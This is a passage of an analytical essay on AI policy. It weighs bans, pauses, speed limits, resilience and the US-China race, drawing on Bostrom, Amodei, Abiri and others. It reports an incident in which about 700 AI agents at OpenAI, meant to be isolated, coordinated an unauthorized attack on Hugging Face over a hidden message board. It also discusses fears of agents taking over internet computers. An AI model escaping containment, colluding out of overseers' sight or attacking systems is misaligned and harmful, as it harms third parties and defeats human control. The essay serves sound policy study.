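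How much Bostrom disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares depends on how risky launching advanced AI is and whether research can reduce that risk. If the risk were above 97 percent and research could not reduce it, never launching would be the best choice in his model too. But if the risk started at 99 percent and research could remove even 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best choice in his model would be to wait about 35 years and launch at a risk of 69 percent. No supporter of a ban would accept that risk, nor would most people who care whether humanity survives.

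A ban on developing advanced AI can be reasonable even if the risk is uncertain. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and gives real weight to future generations can support a ban, provided that governments can enforce it and safety research continues in the meantime. But a ban broad enough to stop researchers from studying advanced systems might also stop them from learning how to make those systems safe.

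### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, staff at several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. It has 1,171 signatures, most of them reported by July 28 in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signers, who include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the results. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they want the tools developed because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

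That month, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. About 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

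No one was hurt, and the economic damage was small. A follower of Wildavsky might call this trial and error at its best, since a minor failure exposed a problem while people could still fix it. We can't estimate how likely a catastrophe is from one incident. But Bostrom's plan for a late pause depends on a company being able to keep its systems contained while it tests them, and the incident undermines that assumption.

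In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's guess, although he has a commercial incentive to give a lower estimate.

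He proposes three steps:

1. **Evaluators inside companies.** Outside experts get the same access as employees, check that the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances, with government support where competition law would otherwise get in the way.
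3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when systems were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's systems can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's case for pausing late, except that Amodei thinks the time to slow down has already come.

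*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. It suggests a law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators inside companies, and would set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. The adaptive speed limits that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied could guide such a law.

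Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to go public. A slower race could benefit whichever company is ahead. That is a good reason not to let the leading company write the rules, but it doesn't show whether slowing down is wise.

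### Three cases against slowing down

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries and spread propaganda. The first worry is that rules might deprive Americans of the benefits of AI, and the second is that they might help the country's rivals.

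Matthew Petti argues in Reason that the safety movement is making AI less safe. He thinks fear of superintelligence leads people to favor letting an unaccountable monopoly control AI. If governments banned uncontrolled research, he argues, the public would know less about what AI can do and would lack the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. He also questions several assumptions behind the fear, including that AI could outdo people at every kind of task and that greater intelligence would be enough to overcome human resistance.

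Petti's worry about monopoly is well founded. Strict rules are easier for a rich company to follow than for a small one, and a secretive government program could be worse than either kind of company. But rules can also make companies more open. Giving evaluators the same access as employees and letting them publish their findings would tell the public more than it knows now. His argument is strongest against schemes that concentrate AI in one place, and much weaker against a duty to test systems and report incidents.

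Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some changes, are enough. He sees AI as a collection of tools used in fields such as medicine, commerce and defense, each with its own rules already, rather than as a single thing to regulate. He notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, a former antitrust regulator who rarely agrees with Trump, have both said that existing law covers dangerous AI.

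This is sensible for most uses. A medical regulator, for example, knows more about a diagnostic tool than an AI agency would. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage while their developer was testing them, when they were not a product in any of these fields, so a regulator that looked only at uses would have acted too late. Courts can make a company pay for such damage afterwards, which gives it a reason to be careful, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. Thierer's argument from Hayek is also weak against a rule requiring companies to contain their experiments.

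### Preparing for harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject a choice between racing to superintelligence and preserving things as they are. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to change society a great deal, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations can adapt. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a way to improve them. Two of the three set out a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

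Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable AI systems to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely mainly on making each system safe or keeping it out of the wrong hands. They call resilience, Wildavsky's remedy for unforeseen harm, the most neglected defense against AI's dangers. For example, a hospital could keep working offline during a cyberattack, and companies that make DNA to order could check orders for parts of deadly viruses. Such measures help even if the dangerous system comes from a country that ignored every agreement.

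They accept that slowing down can buy valuable time, and object only when people treat the status quo as a goal in itself. One of their examples is resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers.

They also doubt that AI is about to take over AI research. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. This doesn't quite contradict the laboratory staff, because an agent that can't write a good paper may still do most of the programming behind one and speed up the people who can. But it suggests that forecasts based on tasks with clear right answers may overestimate the pace of progress.

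Resilience is worth building no matter who is right about the pace of AI development, but it would help little against a system that could defeat all the defenses at once.

### Would safety rules lose the race?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the argument that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. Abiri says this argument depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that safety rules slow a country down enough to matter, and that developing advanced AI first makes the country safer despite the risks of rushing.

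He has good evidence against the first. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American system's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps shrank even though American companies attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2024, and the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. Gaps on tests shrink as both sides approach a perfect score, so these figures exaggerate how far China had caught up. Still, they make it hard to believe that moving a few months faster would give anyone a permanent advantage.

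But short leads are also a problem for people who want to slow down, because a country that slows alone can soon lose its lead. How much it loses depends on the kind of rule. Suppose the lead is six months. A testing requirement that delays every new system by one month reduces the lead to five months, where it stays. A speed limit that makes progress 20 percent slower shrinks the lead by 2.4 months every year and eliminates it in two and a half years.

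Abiri says that well-designed rules often don't hold back innovation and may help it. Most of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, which one review found to have generally small effects on competitiveness. The same may well be true of audits and incident reports, but not of limits on the pace of AI development, which are meant to slow it down. People who want such limits therefore have to acknowledge the delay and argue either that the safety is worth it or that rivals will slow down too.

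Rivals may face more constraints than Vance's argument implies. In 2023, China dropped a plan to license every generative AI service but kept security assessments and strict content rules. According to Abiri, the US and Chinese governments each point to the other as a reason to avoid binding limits. If both fear losing control of AI more than coming second, both would gain from a verifiable agreement to slow down. Without verification, each has reason to cheat or to suspect the other of cheating.

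The third assumption is least convincing when the danger is AI that nobody can control, because a country that gets such a system first only faces the danger sooner. If the danger is instead a hostile government with better weapons, getting advanced AI first may protect people.

### What inflated estimates cost

Critics of AI safety often say that alarming forecasts themselves do harm. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check such forecasts. One team would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes. A separate team of insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, and the two teams would repeat the process. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one government exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over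 Atlanta.

The method is meant to correct two mistakes. One is judging risks only by past events, which misses anything that hasn't happened yet. The other is fearing AI in general without asking how a particular disaster would unfold. Keeping the teams apart matters because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, especially to the person who wrote it.

The paper doesn't say how much inflated estimates have cost, but an example shows how they could waste money. Suppose an attack like the one Amodei fears would do $300 billion of damage. If the chance is one in 20 each year, the expected loss is $15 billion a year, and a safety rule that prevents the attack for $1 billion a year is well worth it. If the chance is really one in 1,000, the expected loss is only $300 million a year, and the rule wastes $700 million a year.

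Bostrom's model allows a similar comparison for superintelligence. Suppose research removes a tenth of the risk each year. If the true risk is 5 percent but people believe it is 50 percent, they wait nine years unnecessarily and lose about 18 percent of their life expectancy. If the true risk is 50 percent but people believe it is 5 percent, they launch immediately and lose about 23 percent of the life expectancy they could have had. So the two mistakes are about equally bad for people now alive. But the model's high death rate overstates the harm of waiting, and the model leaves out everyone who might have lived later, so underestimating the risk is really much worse than overestimating it.

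Insurance underwriters can't settle the question of extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect on a claim. They could greatly improve the debate about smaller catastrophes, where people on both sides now mostly describe the risks without quantifying them.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Much of the dispute is about facts, and evidence could narrow it:

| Question of fact | Evidence that would help |
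|---|---|
| How likely is advanced AI to escape control? | Records of incidents, and tests that a system can't recognize as tests |
| Does research on current systems make later ones safer? | Whether fixes found on one system still work on its successors |
| How fast is AI automating AI research? | Trials on long, open-ended research projects |
| How much would safety rules slow a country down? | Development times before and after a rule takes effect |
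| Would rivals keep to an agreement? | Trial inspections of large computing centers |

The answers could change people's positions considerably. Reason reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next decade at 10 percent. At that level of risk, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, launching immediately would be optimal in Bostrom's model. Replacing his death rate with the real one would make it optimal to wait several years.

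Even if everyone had the same figures, people would still disagree about how much future generations count and whose interests come first among the living. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so someone who gives priority to the worst off should want to move faster. A healthy 25-year-old has more time to wait. People also differ in how much freedom they would give up for safety, and in whether they fear a powerful government more than a powerful AI.

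Evidence can't settle who should make the decision either. Häggström wants most of humanity to agree to the gamble, Karpf doesn't trust companies to set their own pace, and Petti doesn't want companies or the government to have a monopoly. Even a correct estimate of the risk would not give the people who made it the right to take that risk for everyone else.
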